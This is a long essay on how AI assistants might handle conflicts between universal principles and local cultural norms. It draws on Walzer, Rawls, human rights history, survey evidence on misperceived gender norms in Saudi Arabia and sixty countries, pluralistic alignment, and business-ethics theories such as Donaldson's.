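In *Thick and Thin* (1994), Walzer recalls seeing pictures of people marching in Prague in 1989 with signs that read simply "Truth" and "Justice". He would have disagreed with the marchers about a good deal, but he understood at once that they wanted an end to arbitrary arrests and official lies. Walzer argues that each society has a full, "thick" morality with its own history and vocabulary. "Thin" morality is what the thick ones have in common, such as prohibitions on murder, torture and tyranny. He doesn't think societies derived their thick moralities from the thin one.

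Thin morality is the easiest of these proposals to defend across cultures, but it gives the daughter the least protection. It condemns men who attack girls on their way to school, but it does not clearly condemn a father who keeps his daughter at home. For the father's case, Walzer would look to the district's thick morality. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he had argued that a society distributes a good like education justly when it follows its members' shared understanding of what the good is for, and that when members disagree, it must give them a proper way to express their disagreement. Susan Moller Okin objected that when men have long held power over women, the understandings that pass for shared are often the men's. Her objection is especially strong in a district where women have had little chance to say what they think schooling is for.

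A developer who adopted only the thin list would refuse to help with violence and persecution but let nearly everything else vary with local norms, including whether women are treated as equals.

### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

Thin morality contains few principles because it includes only what people already share. John Rawls looked instead for principles that people could come to accept, each for their own reasons, which he called an overlapping consensus. A Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist might all support religious freedom without agreeing about God. Rawls was describing the citizens of a liberal democracy. For relations between peoples, he kept a shorter list of urgent rights in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He thought Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration broadly qualified, a range that does not include the right to education.

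Charles Taylor hoped for a wider consensus. He separated the norms that human rights protect from their Western legal form and from the philosophy Westerners use to justify them. He observed that reforming Buddhists in Thailand supported democracy and human rights based on the Buddhist commitment to non-violence, without the Western picture of an individual who holds rights against everybody else.

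Abdullahi An-Na'im, a Sudanese-born legal scholar, argues that human rights need an Islamic justification to take hold in Muslim societies. In *Toward an Islamic Reformation* (1990), he builds on the work of his teacher, Mahmoud Mohamed Taha, who distinguished the verses of the Qur'an revealed in Mecca from those revealed later in Medina. Classical jurists generally held that when two verses conflicted, the later one overrode the earlier. Taha instead gave priority to the Meccan verses, because he read them as a lasting message of equality and the Medinan ones as rules suited to a seventh-century community. On this reading, a Medinan verse on men's guardianship of women loses its legal force where women no longer depend on men for safety and income. This remains a minority view, and the Sudanese government executed Taha for apostasy in 1985.

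A less radical argument is enough to support girls' schooling. Many Muslims cite a saying of the Prophet that seeking knowledge is a duty for every Muslim. When the Taliban barred women from universities in December 2022, the Grand Imam of al-Azhar in Cairo said the ban contradicted Islamic law. If the father has brought up his religion, an assistant can offer him reasons of this kind. Rawls thought it legitimate to argue from other people's beliefs as long as one was open about it. For an assistant, that would mean presenting the reasons as those Muslim scholars give, not its own.

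Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues make a similar argument about AI policy in Europe, North America and East Asia. They think misunderstanding causes more of the mistrust between these regions than people suppose. Western commentators, for example, often describe China's social credit system as a single score for every citizen, when it is a collection of separate schemes. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue that even where real disagreements remain, governments can agree on practical rules without first settling abstract principles, as they have in arms treaties. They would rather have norms that several value systems support than a global consensus on fundamental values.

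People who agree on a rule for different reasons may apply it differently. If the father accepts that girls should have an education because educated mothers raise healthier children, he may think his daughter has already had enough. Similarly, *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion* cites a survey of AI ethics guidelines that found that they agree on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy, but differ on what these mean and why they matter. More specific wording helps, since "the same years of schooling as her brother" leaves less to interpret than "an education". Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues add that a rule with several independent justifications can be sturdier than a rule with one, because people can give up any one of them and still have reason to keep the rule.

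### Whether human rights are Western

Human rights give the daughter the clearest support of these proposals, but they also attract the most suspicion. When the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, it had only 58 members. Most of Africa and much of Asia were under colonial rule and had no vote, and Saudi Arabia was among the eight members that abstained. Critics also see the emphasis on what individuals may claim, rather than what they owe their families, as Western. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that global AI rules could repeat the colonial pattern if people in the global South don't help to shape them.

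The membership figures are misleading about who wrote the Declaration. Hansa Mehta of India objected to the phrase "all men" in Article 1, which became "all human beings". P. C. Chang of China, the drafting commission's vice-chairman, brought Confucian ideas into the discussions and opposed any reference to God or nature. Charles Malik of Lebanon was one of the most influential drafters, and Hernán Santa Cruz of Chile pressed for economic and social rights. Shaista Ikramullah of Pakistan defended equal rights in marriage, partly to guard against child marriage.

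Critics can reply that these were members of an elite, and that Chang and Malik had doctorates from Columbia and Harvard. That is a fair point about representation, and nobody can show that the peasants of 1948 would have voted for Article 26. But where an idea comes from doesn't determine whether it is sound. The modern doctrine of state sovereignty, which governments often invoke against human rights, also owes a great deal to Europe. Many people outside the West now make rights claims for themselves. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), for instance, brings together civil-society groups from the global North and what it calls the Global Majority to press for human rights in digital governance.

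Human rights also protect culture, since everyone has the right to take part in the cultural life of a community. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) identifies gaps in how AI governance deals with this right. An assistant that lectured the father and called his customs backward would not be upholding the Declaration well.

### The "Asian values" debate

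In the early 1990s several Asian leaders, most prominently Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Mahathir Mohamad of Malaysia, argued that their societies put family, duty and social order ahead of individual liberty. Their best argument was partly economic. They said poor countries needed stability and growth before they could adopt Western-style freedoms, and they could point to Singapore, which had become rich within a generation. They also noticed that Western governments lectured others about civil liberties but said much less about food and housing.

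Asian governments met in Bangkok in 1993 to prepare for that year's world conference on human rights in Vienna. Their declaration accepted that human rights are universal in nature but asked others to consider them in the light of "national and regional particularities" and different historical, cultural and religious backgrounds. In a United Nations (2013) booklet for the Vienna conference's twentieth anniversary, a participant from a South African women's group recalls widespread fears that the conference would break apart over which rights came first. Instead, the delegates adopted the Vienna Declaration by consensus, according to the University of Toronto's law library. They kept the Bangkok wording about particularities but moved it into a subordinate clause. Governments must bear these differences in mind, but they must still protect all human rights, whatever their political, economic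 and cultural systems. They also may not use a lack of development as an excuse for curtailing rights.

Other Asians had already disputed what their leaders said about Asia. More than a hundred non-governmental organisations from the region met in Bangkok that spring and declared that cultural practices must not override universally accepted rights, including women's rights. Kim Dae-jung, later president of South Korea, answered Lee by citing the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who held that a people could remove a ruler who governed badly. Amartya Sen pointed to traditions of tolerance in India and argued that no single set of values covers a continent with more than half the world's population. He also found little evidence that authoritarian rule speeds up growth.

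Some philosophers defend the milder claim that Westerners have something to learn from the value that Confucian thought and the African ethic of Ubuntu place on harmony and relationships. *A preliminary consequential evaluation of the roles of cultures in human rights* argues that even an accurate account of those values wouldn't support this claim, and that it is better to justify a right by its consequences than by its fit with a culture. The milder claim can still affect an assistant's advice, for instance by making the assistant slower to treat a conflict with one's parents as a reason to leave home.

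The leaders' arguments give the father almost no support. They were mostly about political liberties such as free speech and opposition parties, and in Bangkok the same governments reaffirmed women's equal participation in society. Singapore under Lee educated its girls. Someone who cites "Asian values" to defend keeping a daughter at home is defending something that the best-known advocates of those values didn't support.

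### When rights conflict

Cansu Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, objects that the Declaration fails where people most need guidance. Everybody can agree that privacy and health are valuable, she argues, but the difficulty begins when one has to give way to the other. AI systems that diagnose illness need patients' data. If developers can build them without violating anyone's privacy, then rights, utilitarianism and Kant's ethics all recommend doing so. If they can't, the Declaration offers no way to decide how much privacy to give up for patients who are ill now. A utilitarian can try to reduce overall harm, and a Kantian can ask what patients have consented to. Canca would use the Declaration to spot problems and moral philosophy to solve them.

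Canca is right about the Declaration itself, which fits on a page, but the Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* argues that human rights include far more than this one text. Courts have spent decades deciding what fairness requires in specific cases and how to balance one right against another. UNESCO's Recommendation draws on this practice and calls for any limit on a right to be lawful, necessary and proportionate, a test that developers can adapt for local norms. Chatham House adds that there are many versions of ethics and no international agreement on any of them. Canca's utilitarian and Kantian could well disagree about the patients' data, and she gives no rule for choosing between them.

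Legal tests still require moral judgement. A judge must decide whether a limit on a right is proportionate, and two judges may weigh the same facts differently. A developer can expect to use rights to settle easy conflicts and to structure the discussion of hard ones. The conflict between the father's right to choose a kind of education and his daughter's right to have one is fairly easy, since he can choose the kind without denying her an education.

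### Culture as an excuse

Pak-Hang Wong (2020), in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?*, worries about bad actors who violate important values and then use local culture as an excuse. They can claim that their culture lacks the value, as when an official says that people there have never cared about privacy. Or they can claim that it upholds a competing value, such as state intervention for the common good. In the daughter's case, a local official could likewise say that families there have never thought girls needed secondary school, or that they value a daughter's duties at home more.

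Many people would answer by citing human rights, but Pak-Hang Wong thinks this answer is incomplete. Human rights theorists have long taken cultural pluralism seriously, but people who apply human rights to AI have mostly ignored it. As a result, they can't explain why culture should count in one case and not in another, and their approach may not carry over easily to non-Western settings. Wong concludes that they need to consider cultural values for both practical and philosophical reasons.

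A developer can take both halves of his argument seriously. If an assistant's rules required it to treat every appeal to culture as an excuse, it would dismiss a mother who wants her daughter taught by women, though her request is about the kind of schooling and a school can often meet it. An assistant required to accept every such appeal would let the official get his way just by mentioning tradition.

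### Finding common ground by dialogue

In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* (2025), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh takes up Pak-Hang Wong's criticism and warns that governments may block global AI rules they see as a new form of colonialism. He also doubts that appealing to dignity is enough, because opposing sides have both invoked it, for example to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly. The father might likewise say that his daughter's dignity requires keeping her away from boys.

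Coeckelbergh wants people from different cultures to find common ground through respectful, continuing dialogue, without fixing it beforehand. He draws on work in information ethics by Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro, and on John Dewey's view of ethics as an experiment that is never finished. The agreement could include human rights alongside other values, and each society would have some freedom to interpret it. He rejects relativism that would make a common ethics impossible, and thinks people may learn better answers from one another than any culture would reach alone.

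It is less clear how such a dialogue should handle disagreements over who may speak in it. If the topic is girls' schooling, women and girls have to take part, because they are the people it most affects. Coeckelbergh asks for participation by people from different cultural backgrounds, and a fair version of that must include the women of each culture as well as its officials. But including them assumes that women have equal standing. Someone who denies this will correctly object that the organisers decided the main point in advance. Any procedure has to start with some principles about who counts, and one that started with the objector's would be no more neutral.

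Coeckelbergh himself doubts that much dialogue is politically possible while nationalism and rivalry between states are growing. As a fallback, he suggests that states accept a few minimal AI rules out of self-interest, because all of them would be worse off without any. Such a bargain might cover weapons, but it probably wouldn't cover the daughter, because governments can keep the peace with one another even if girls in their countries stay at home.

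### Revising the list

A core principle is fixed in the sense that it must be the same in Kabul and Copenhagen at any given time, but dialogue can still change it over the years. UNESCO describes its framework as evolving, and Nussbaum treats her list of capabilities as open to revision. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights improved when its drafters replaced "all men" with "all human beings".

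But revising a principle can also be a way of giving in to a local norm. Suppose a company deletes girls' education from its worldwide principles because the government of one large market objects. Its assistant would still treat every country alike, but the company would have changed its principles everywhere to suit one country's norm. A good reason for revising a principle should make sense to people with no stake in that market. For example, the principle might have turned out to harm the people it was meant to protect, or its authors might have mistaken a habit of their own society for a requirement of justice.

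Governments are the obvious candidates to do the revising because they negotiated the human rights texts, but they have an interest in the outcome. In Vienna they noted the particularly large number of reservations to the women's convention, each declaring that some part of the treaty would not bind the state that made it. Companies aren't obviously better, because a company can usually rewrite its developers' rules without asking anyone. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* proposes a UN institution for AI that would bring regional perspectives into global rules. That would include more views, but a region's representatives may be the same officials who defend the custom.

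One safeguard would be to make protections easier to add than to remove, and to require that the people who would lose a protection take part in any decision to remove it. But a mistaken principle could then stay on the list for a long time, including one added only because its authors were Westerners. The case for removing it would have to come from the people it is supposed to protect. If women in many countries argued that a rule written for their benefit was hurting them, a developer would have a strong reason to drop it. A ministry's assurance that its country's women don't want the rule would be much weaker evidence.

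## Establishing what the local norm is and whose it is

A developer who has chosen her core principles still needs to know which local norms will conflict with them. In early 2018, for example, she would have needed to know whether a Saudi wife could take a job outside the home. The law had stopped requiring the husband's permission in 2011, though many employers still asked for it. In a national survey of married men aged 18 to 35, only 4% said their wives worked outside the home, yet 82% agreed that women should be allowed to. Another group of young married men, in Riyadh, guessed on average that only 44% of their neighbours would agree. These figures come from *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020).

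Law, common practice, majority opinion and beliefs about majority opinion therefore did not all match. The wives, whose work the custom restricted, might have held yet another view, but these surveys included only men. In practice the local norm was that wives did not work outside the home, though many of the men who followed it thought women should be free to break it. An assistant that told a Saudi husband his society disapproved of working wives would have confirmed what he probably believed, but it would have been wrong about most men his age.

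### What a national figure averages over

Researchers working on culturally adaptive AI usually measure majority opinion with the World Values Survey. For one item, people rate on a four-point scale how far they agree that men make better political leaders than women do. Interviewers put this statement to 1,200 Egyptians in the seventh and latest complete wave (World Values Survey, 2023). A random sample of that size usually gives a national percentage within about 3 points of the true one. If a sixth of the sample are women under 30, the margin for those 200 people is about 7 points. The survey therefore estimates opinion in Egypt as a whole much more precisely than opinion among the young Egyptian women who might be using an assistant.

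Survey answers can also become outdated. According to its documentation, the World Values Survey interviewed people in Egypt in June and July 2018, when an Egyptian who is now 25 was still a teenager. Interviewing for the eighth wave began in January 2024, according to the European University Institute's data guide *World Values Survey*.

Men and women often disagree about whether men make better leaders. In a 2024 survey of young people in Southeast Europe, reported in the Friedrich Ebert Foundation's *The Gender Gap Report*, 24.6% of the men and 10.9% of the women agreed that they do. In an older survey by the Pew Research Center, 51% of Senegalese men said that men were better, compared with 23% of Senegalese women. Pew also let people answer that the sexes were equally good, and 59% of the Senegalese women did. An agree-or-disagree statement can't separate those women from anyone who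 thinks women are better. That distinction matters in Brazil, where 15% preferred women and 10% preferred men.

Views on work are split in the same way. For *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?*, Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) used the Gallup World Poll to survey 66,214 people in 60 countries between September 2020 and February 2021. Some were asked whether they agreed that women should have the freedom to work outside the home. A majority agreed in every country, but the gap between men and women ranged from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points.

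| | Women who agreed | Men who agreed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 88.8% | 57.5% | 31.3 |
| Algeria | 84.8% | 53.8% | 31.0 |
| Pakistan | 68.2% | 54.4% | 13.8 |
| Average of 60 countries | 94.4% | 88.2% | 6.2 |

If Jordan had equal numbers of men and women, its national figure would be about 73%, which describes neither sex. A developer might give more weight to women's answers, since the freedom is theirs. But women do not always choose the answer that an outsider would call egalitarian. Nearly a third of Pakistani women did not agree with the statement. Asked whether employers should give women priority for leadership jobs, fewer than half of Algerian women (47.6%) said yes, compared with 14.2% of Algerian men. Some of these answers may be adaptive preferences, and others may be opinions reached after careful thought.

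Age also makes the local norm harder to identify. In a 2010–11 survey cited by the Saudi study, 79% of Saudi men aged 18 to 35 supported women working outside the home, compared with 74% of older men, a small difference in the direction most people would expect. Ipsos' *Mind the Gaps* (2026), a survey of 29 countries, finds that the gaps between men and women on several questions about equality are particularly wide among younger people. A developer who assumes that young users are liberal could therefore be right about young women but wrong about young men.

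A single average also hides how strongly people feel. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three age groups that mildly favour something and a fourth that strongly opposes it, which average out to mild support. The paper's method represents a country with four prompts: one each for young, middle-aged and older people, and one for the country as a whole. It favours answers that none of the prompts strongly rejects, and it makes smaller adjustments when the prompts disagree.

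A simple statistical model motivates the smaller adjustments. Suppose the AI's default answer lies a distance *d* from the country's true preference, and *N* prompts each estimate that preference with variance *v*. The best adjustment then moves the answer a fraction *d*² / (*d*² + *v*/*N*) of the way towards the average of those estimates. With four prompts and a distance of 1, that fraction is 0.8 if the variance is 1 and 0.5 if it is 4. Dao-Sy and colleagues can't apply the formula directly because nobody knows *d*, so they built their method to behave similarly.

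The formula treats disagreement as error around one true national preference, which makes sense for a pollster estimating an average. But when a Jordanian woman wants to work, her view is a real disagreement with others in her country, not an error. The four prompts also divide a country by age but not by sex, so a split like Jordan's would be lost within each prompt before the method compared them.

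### The Saudi experiment

The Saudi researchers suspected pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold a view but think most others reject it. In October 2017 they brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35, all with some college education, to a hotel in Riyadh. The men came in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city, and the average man knew about half the others in his group. Each man said anonymously, on his own phone, whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. He then guessed how many of the others in the room had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card.

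On average, 87% of the men agreed, but they guessed that 63% did. Nearly three-quarters guessed too low, even though they were guessing about their own neighbours.

The men may have said what they thought researchers wanted to hear. To check this, the team had half of the roughly 1,500 men in its national survey answer the question directly and the other half answer through a list experiment, in which a man reports only how many statements on a list he supports. Some lists include the sensitive statement and some don't, so the difference between the average counts gives the share who support it without revealing any one man's view. The indirect method put support at 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly.

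In the hotel, a randomly chosen half of the men saw a chart of how their group had really answered. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. The chart raised sign-ups from 23% to 32%. Among men who had guessed too low, sign-ups rose from 21% to 34%. Among those who had guessed too high, they fell from 31% to 28%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to show firmly that the two kinds of men responded differently.

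Three to five months later, researchers phoned the men and got usable answers from 381. Among those who had seen the chart, 16% said their wives had since applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of those who hadn't. The share whose wives had interviewed for one was also higher, at 6% compared with 1%. The share of wives working outside the home was 7% in one group and 9% in the other, which isn't a reliable difference. The men who had seen the chart still gave higher estimates of their neighbours' support, 57% compared with 44%.

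Husbands made the choices in that experiment, so the team also tested how the information affected women. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a day's work as interviewers, either by phone from home or in a shopping mall for 20% more pay. Some first learned that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home. This information raised the share choosing the mall from 18% to about 33%, and more women turned up to do the work. Knowing more accurately what men thought changed what some women were willing to do, though one day's work is a limited test.

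The evidence has other limits. The follow-up relied on husbands' reports, the men were young and fairly well educated, and Saudi women's employment has risen sharply since. The question also asked only whether women should be "allowed" to work, and a man can think the law should let them and still expect his own wife to ask him first. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* put the same questions to male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh and largely confirmed that people underestimate support, but it found markedly different patterns on three further questions about how women's work affects the family. A developer who took the 82% as evidence that young Saudi men had liberal views of marriage would be reading far too much into one question.

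### Misjudged norms in sixty countries

The later survey of 60 countries shows that Saudi men were not unusual. Interviewers asked people how many of 100 random men and 100 random women in their country would support women's freedom to work outside the home. People in every country guessed too low, by an average of 21 points overall, 29 for men's support and 13 for women's. In Tanzania and Turkey, more than 80% of men supported this freedom, but people believed most men did not.

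Part of the gap arises because guesses can't exceed 100%. In the Netherlands, 99.8% of people supported the freedom, so almost any wrong guess had to be too low. Cautious people may also have chosen numbers near the middle of the scale. But caution alone would not lead people to mistake majority support among the Tanzanian and Turkish men for minority support.

People also misjudged support for giving women priority in leadership jobs, though not always in the same direction. In South Africa, more than 90% of men supported the policy, but people thought only a minority did. In Canada, people believed that almost 70% of women supported it, but fewer than half did. Overall, people overestimated support in 20 countries, with the largest error in Poland. Bursztyn and colleagues attribute most of the global pattern to people overestimating how common the minority view is and exaggerating the difference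 between what men and women think.

### Adapting to a mistaken norm

None of these surveys involved AI, but an assistant could pick up the same mistakes from its training text or its raters. People who think their view is unpopular tend to keep it to themselves, so the text a model learns from may overrepresent the view that people assume is popular. A model asked how a man from Turkey would answer could then give what Turks believe about Turkish men, which is wrong by a wide margin. Hiring local raters may not help, because a rater deciding whether a reply suits her country is judging what other people there would accept, which people in all 60 countries got wrong.

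An assistant that describes a norm to its users can also affect the norm, because the description can change what they think the people around them believe. As part of the 60-country project, researchers asked about 500 people in Texas how much Americans supported giving women priority in leadership jobs, then told some of them the true figures. Those people learned that support among American men was about 11 points higher than they had thought, and they raised their estimates of support among Texan men and their own male co-workers by almost 8 points.

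The researchers gave people accurate figures, and nobody tested a false one, but the Saudi results suggest what it might do. A husband whose assistant wrongly tells him that most Saudi men disapprove of working wives has another reason to keep his wife at home. His neighbours see her staying at home and take it as a sign that he disapproves. An assistant that repeated the mistake to millions of husbands could help preserve a custom that most of them would be glad to drop. An earlier version of the 60-country paper, Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), reports that real and perceived support are both correlated with women's employment, but women's employment may also shape what people believe.

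Accurate figures won't always help women who want change. Where most men do object, the true number would confirm a wife's fears. In Canada, it might weaken a policy meant to benefit women, though most Canadian women did not support that policy. The argument for accurate figures is that users deciding how to live among other people need to know what those people think. An assistant that describes a norm should therefore say whose opinion it is reporting and how old the evidence is. "In a 2018 survey, about four in five young married men said women should be allowed to work outside the home" is more useful to a Saudi woman than "Saudi society is conservative", and easier to check.

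### When opinion splits 65 to 35

Even a developer who knows exactly what people in a country think has to decide what to do when they disagree. In an invented example, 65% of a country's adults think a wife should get her husband's agreement before taking a job, and 35% think the decision is hers alone. Half the adults are women. Men split 80 to 20, and women split 50 to 50. A thousand married women, split evenly like women overall, ask an assistant what they should do.

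One assistant always gives the majority view, so it tells all thousand women to get their husbands' agreement. The half who disagree with that advice are worst off, because the assistant never tells them that many people share their opinion. The developer found a majority only by counting men as well as women, since the women alone are evenly split.

A second assistant samples views in proportion to how many people hold them. It tells about 650 of the women to get agreement and about 350 that the decision is theirs. This preserves the minority view in the country as a whole, but chance determines which advice each woman hears, so two sisters with the same problem could get opposite advice. Across the whole adult population, sampling would also give more people an answer they reject than the majority rule does. Under the majority rule, 35% of people get such an answer. Under sampling, 65%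 of people have a 35% chance of hearing the other side's answer and 35% have a 65% chance, which comes to 45.5%.

A third assistant lays out the range of opinion. Every woman hears the reasons on both sides, so nobody gets only the view she rejects, but a woman who wanted a recommendation has to work one out herself. If the assistant leaves out the proportions, people in the majority can complain that it makes a 65–35 split look even, and a wife may be unprepared for the reaction she gets at home. Someone also has to decide which views belong in the range. A developer committed to women's equal standing would have the assistant report that many people expect a wife to ask, without presenting her subordination as one reasonable option among others.

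These systems only partly match the forms of pluralism that Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). An Overton-pluralistic model, like the third assistant, presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public will tolerate. A distributionally pluralistic model, like the second assistant, gives each answer about as often as a population does. A steerably pluralistic model takes on whatever perspective someone specifies.

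If a company steers a steerable model to a country and accepts the most common answer, the model becomes the assistant that always gives the majority view. Users could do the steering themselves. A wife might say that she and her husband make big decisions together, or that she has already decided and wants help telling him. She would then get much better advice than any of the three assistants above could give her. But if a husband tells the assistant that he believes in his authority and wants to stop his wife from working, she loses out, and she isn't in the conversation.

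Giving answers in the same proportions as a surveyed population is easier to defend in research than in advice. *Measuring the Machine* argues that evaluators should compare whole distributions of answers with survey results instead of reducing a model's values to a single verdict. A social scientist who wants a model to imitate a thousand survey respondents would want roughly 650 answers of one kind and 350 of the other. But a woman asking for advice about a job would receive only one of those answers, and an opinion picked at random from her neighbours' would not help her decide.

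### Language, country and culture

To adapt to local norms, an assistant has to identify which population a user belongs to. Often it has only the language of her message or the country she is writing from, and neither reliably indicates the other or her culture.

In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in 20 languages, telling each model to answer as an average person from one of 20 countries. They tried to choose languages that had many native speakers and were associated mainly with one country, which gave language a good chance of indicating the country. Even so, the countries include Spain, Portugal and Egypt. Most native Spanish speakers live in the Americas, most Portuguese speakers live in Brazil, and Arabic is also the language of Jordan and Algeria.

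With American models, asking in English brought answers closer to American values and asking in Chinese brought them closer to Chinese values, while with Chinese models the pattern was reversed. These models were of the GPT-4o generation, so the details may have changed. The instructions also did not specify a sex or age for the "average person", so even a perfect answer would not have shown whether men and women disagreed.

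A person's country is also an unreliable guide to their language. For its survey of 60 countries, the Gallup team needed translations for 108 combinations of country and language. A company that offers one language per country will reach some citizens in their second language and others not at all. The people it misses often belong to minorities whose customs differ from the national pattern, so its account of the local norm may also leave out their opinions.

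A user's country also doesn't determine their culture. A Kurdish family in Istanbul and a Turkish family in Berlin may each follow customs that their neighbours don't share. Customs differ by region, religion and class among people of the same nationality. Even knowing the user's community would not reveal their own opinion, as in the example of the invented country, where women were evenly divided.

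Each cue supports a narrower conclusion. Suppose a woman who grew up in Amman now lives in Berlin, and asks in Arabic whether she needs her husband's permission to work. Her message shows which language to reply in. Because she lives in Berlin, the assistant should start with German law on her right to take a job, whatever the custom in Jordan. If she mentions where she grew up, the assistant has some reason to think that relatives there may object, but judging by the Jordanian figures, her mother and father could well disagree about it. The assistant can ask her what her family expects and what she wants to do.

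## Deciding when a local norm may change the answer

After describing a local norm accurately, a developer must still decide what the norm may change in an assistant's answer. Suppose a 24-year-old man in Lucknow, in northern India, wants to marry a colleague from a caste that his parents consider lower than theirs. They object, and many of their neighbours would too. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 30,000 Indian adults, published in 2021, 62% said it was very important to stop men in their community from marrying into other castes. Indian law allows the marriage. He asks an assistant, in Hindi, what he should do.

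The norm against marrying outside one's caste could affect the reply's wording, its advice, the facts it includes or its moral verdict, listed here roughly from least to most serious. Adapting the wording mostly makes a reply easier to use. Adapting the advice or the facts affects what the man can find out and do, and adapting the moral verdict can harm people who aren't part of the conversation.

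### What adaptation can change

An assistant can usually follow local norms of language and courtesy without doing harm. Hindi has three words for "you", and a son writing to his father normally uses the most respectful. An assistant helping him draft a letter should use it too, since a blunter word could insult the father and weaken the son's case. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) calls conventions of this kind "contextual rules", which people often follow out of tradition, and argues that researchers have neglected them in favour of broad principles like harmlessness. But etiquette can also express rank. If the assistant used the respectful word for the son's father and a familiar one for his fiancée's father because of their castes, it would be treating her family as inferior.

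Examples and emphasis can also vary. The assistant might suggest an uncle as a go-between, where it would suggest a counsellor to a man in Stockholm, and it might say more about his parents' feelings, so that the advice suits his family. But emphasis can steer him even when every statement is true. If the answer devotes four paragraphs to his parents' grief and half a line at the end to his right to marry, he will probably conclude that he ought to give way.

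He also needs a description of the local rules. In 2018 India's Supreme Court held that two adults who choose to marry don't need the consent of their family, community or clan. Many families enforce the opposite rule, sometimes violently, and he should know about both. As with the Saudi husbands, exaggerating the norm could strengthen it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains why an AI system needs to draw on such rules. A worker who agrees to carry boxes knows she shouldn't knock over a vase, even if nobody mentioned it, because the norms around her job fill the gaps in her instructions. The paper conjectures that AI systems will need to use norms in a similar way, but it distinguishes this from building one community's values into the system.

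Practical advice must account for local rules even when they are unjust. A civil wedding under India's Special Marriage Act requires 30 days' public notice, which can alert hostile relatives. Two Hindus of different castes can avoid the notice by marrying under the Hindu Marriage Act. An assistant could explain this to a man whose parents oppose his intercaste marriage, suggest that he talk to a sympathetic aunt first, and mention the special police cells and safe houses that the Supreme Court called for. Advice that ignored the danger could get him hurt. However, if an assistant advises thousands of couples to wait, fewer couples will set an example for others, and the norm will last longer. The assistant can at least make clear that its advice is about risk and that the risk doesn't make his parents right.

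Withholding facts is harder to defend. Tact can justify leaving something for later, and a man who wants to apologise to his mother after a quarrel doesn't need an explanation of constitutional law. But if he asks whether his parents can stop him, he needs to know about the 2018 judgment. Leaving it out is worse than giving advice that seems too deferential to parents, because he can discount the advice but may not know that anything was omitted. A local norm may therefore affect when and how gently the assistant gives him a fact, but very rarely whether he gets it.

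The man might also want a moral judgement. If he asks whether it is wrong to marry against his parents' wishes, the assistant can give duties to parents more weight if he does. If he asks whether it is wrong to marry someone from a lower caste, the answer shouldn't depend on where he lives. An assistant that said yes in Lucknow and no in London would have given up the principle that people have equal worth. Giving no verdict also has risks. *Reconciling Cultural Differences*, an essay on how AI should handle conflicting cultural values, warns against tact that becomes "a veneer of neutrality that tacitly condones harm". A developer who wants the assistant to stay out of moral questions should apply that policy in every language, because condemning caste prejudice in English while avoiding the subject in Hindi would not be neutral.

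Requests for help restricting another person call for the most caution. Suppose a father asks the assistant to work out from photographs where his son and his son's partner are living, so that he can bring his son home. Customs differ on how much authority parents have, and the assistant should help with ordinary limits, such as those on a ten-year-old's phone use. But this son is an adult, and he has no chance to give his side. The assistant shouldn't help find the couple, even if most of the father's neighbours would. It can help the father write to his son about his disappointment or decline the invitation to the couple's wedding.

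### Rules from business ethics

Managers of multinational companies faced a similar problem long before AI developers did. In the 1980s the American philosopher Thomas Donaldson asked what these managers should do when a host country's standards on pollution, discrimination or pay seemed too low to people in the home country. Applying the home country's standards might be right, or it might disrespect the host country's culture.

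In his best-known answer, "Values in Tension" (*Harvard Business Review*, 1996), Donaldson argued that some conflicts arise because two countries are at different stages of economic development. In these cases, a manager should ask whether people at home would accept the practice if their own country were at a similar stage. Lower wages often pass this test. Other conflicts arise from cultural tradition, such as the exchange of gifts between business partners in Japan. Here, a manager may go along with the practice only if she could not do business successfully in the country without it and it does not violate a core human value. Donaldson's core values were respect for human dignity, respect for basic rights and good citizenship.

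The requirement that a practice be necessary for business works less well for an AI developer, because a company can always claim that customers expect something. The developer could instead ask whether the assistant can be useful to people in the country without making the adaptation. For example, an assistant can help a family in Lucknow plan a wedding without ranking castes.

Donaldson had earlier proposed ten fundamental rights as a minimum for companies. Enderle (2015), in *'Business and Human Rights' from Donaldson to Ruggie*, wasn't persuaded by Donaldson's philosophical justification of the list but praised his account of the accompanying duties. These are to avoid depriving people of a right, to help protect them from others who would, and to aid those who have lost it. Donaldson didn't hold companies to every duty for every right. Distinguishing the duties helps explain why an assistant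 that finds the couple for the father, and so helps deprive them of their freedom, does something much worse than one that fails to help protect that freedom because it forgets to tell the son about safe houses.

Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee then developed a more complete theory, integrative social contracts theory. In *Ties That Bind* (1999), they imagined a contract that people doing business anywhere in the world would accept. The contract leaves each community some "moral free space" in which to make its own norms. A norm is authentic if most members follow it and approve of it, and if members can speak against it and can leave the community. An authentic norm binds the community's members unless it conflicts with a hypernorm, a principle so fundamental that people can use it to judge other norms. Freeman and Harris (2009) see the theory as an attempt to avoid relativism through universal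 principles while giving communities a say in their own rules.

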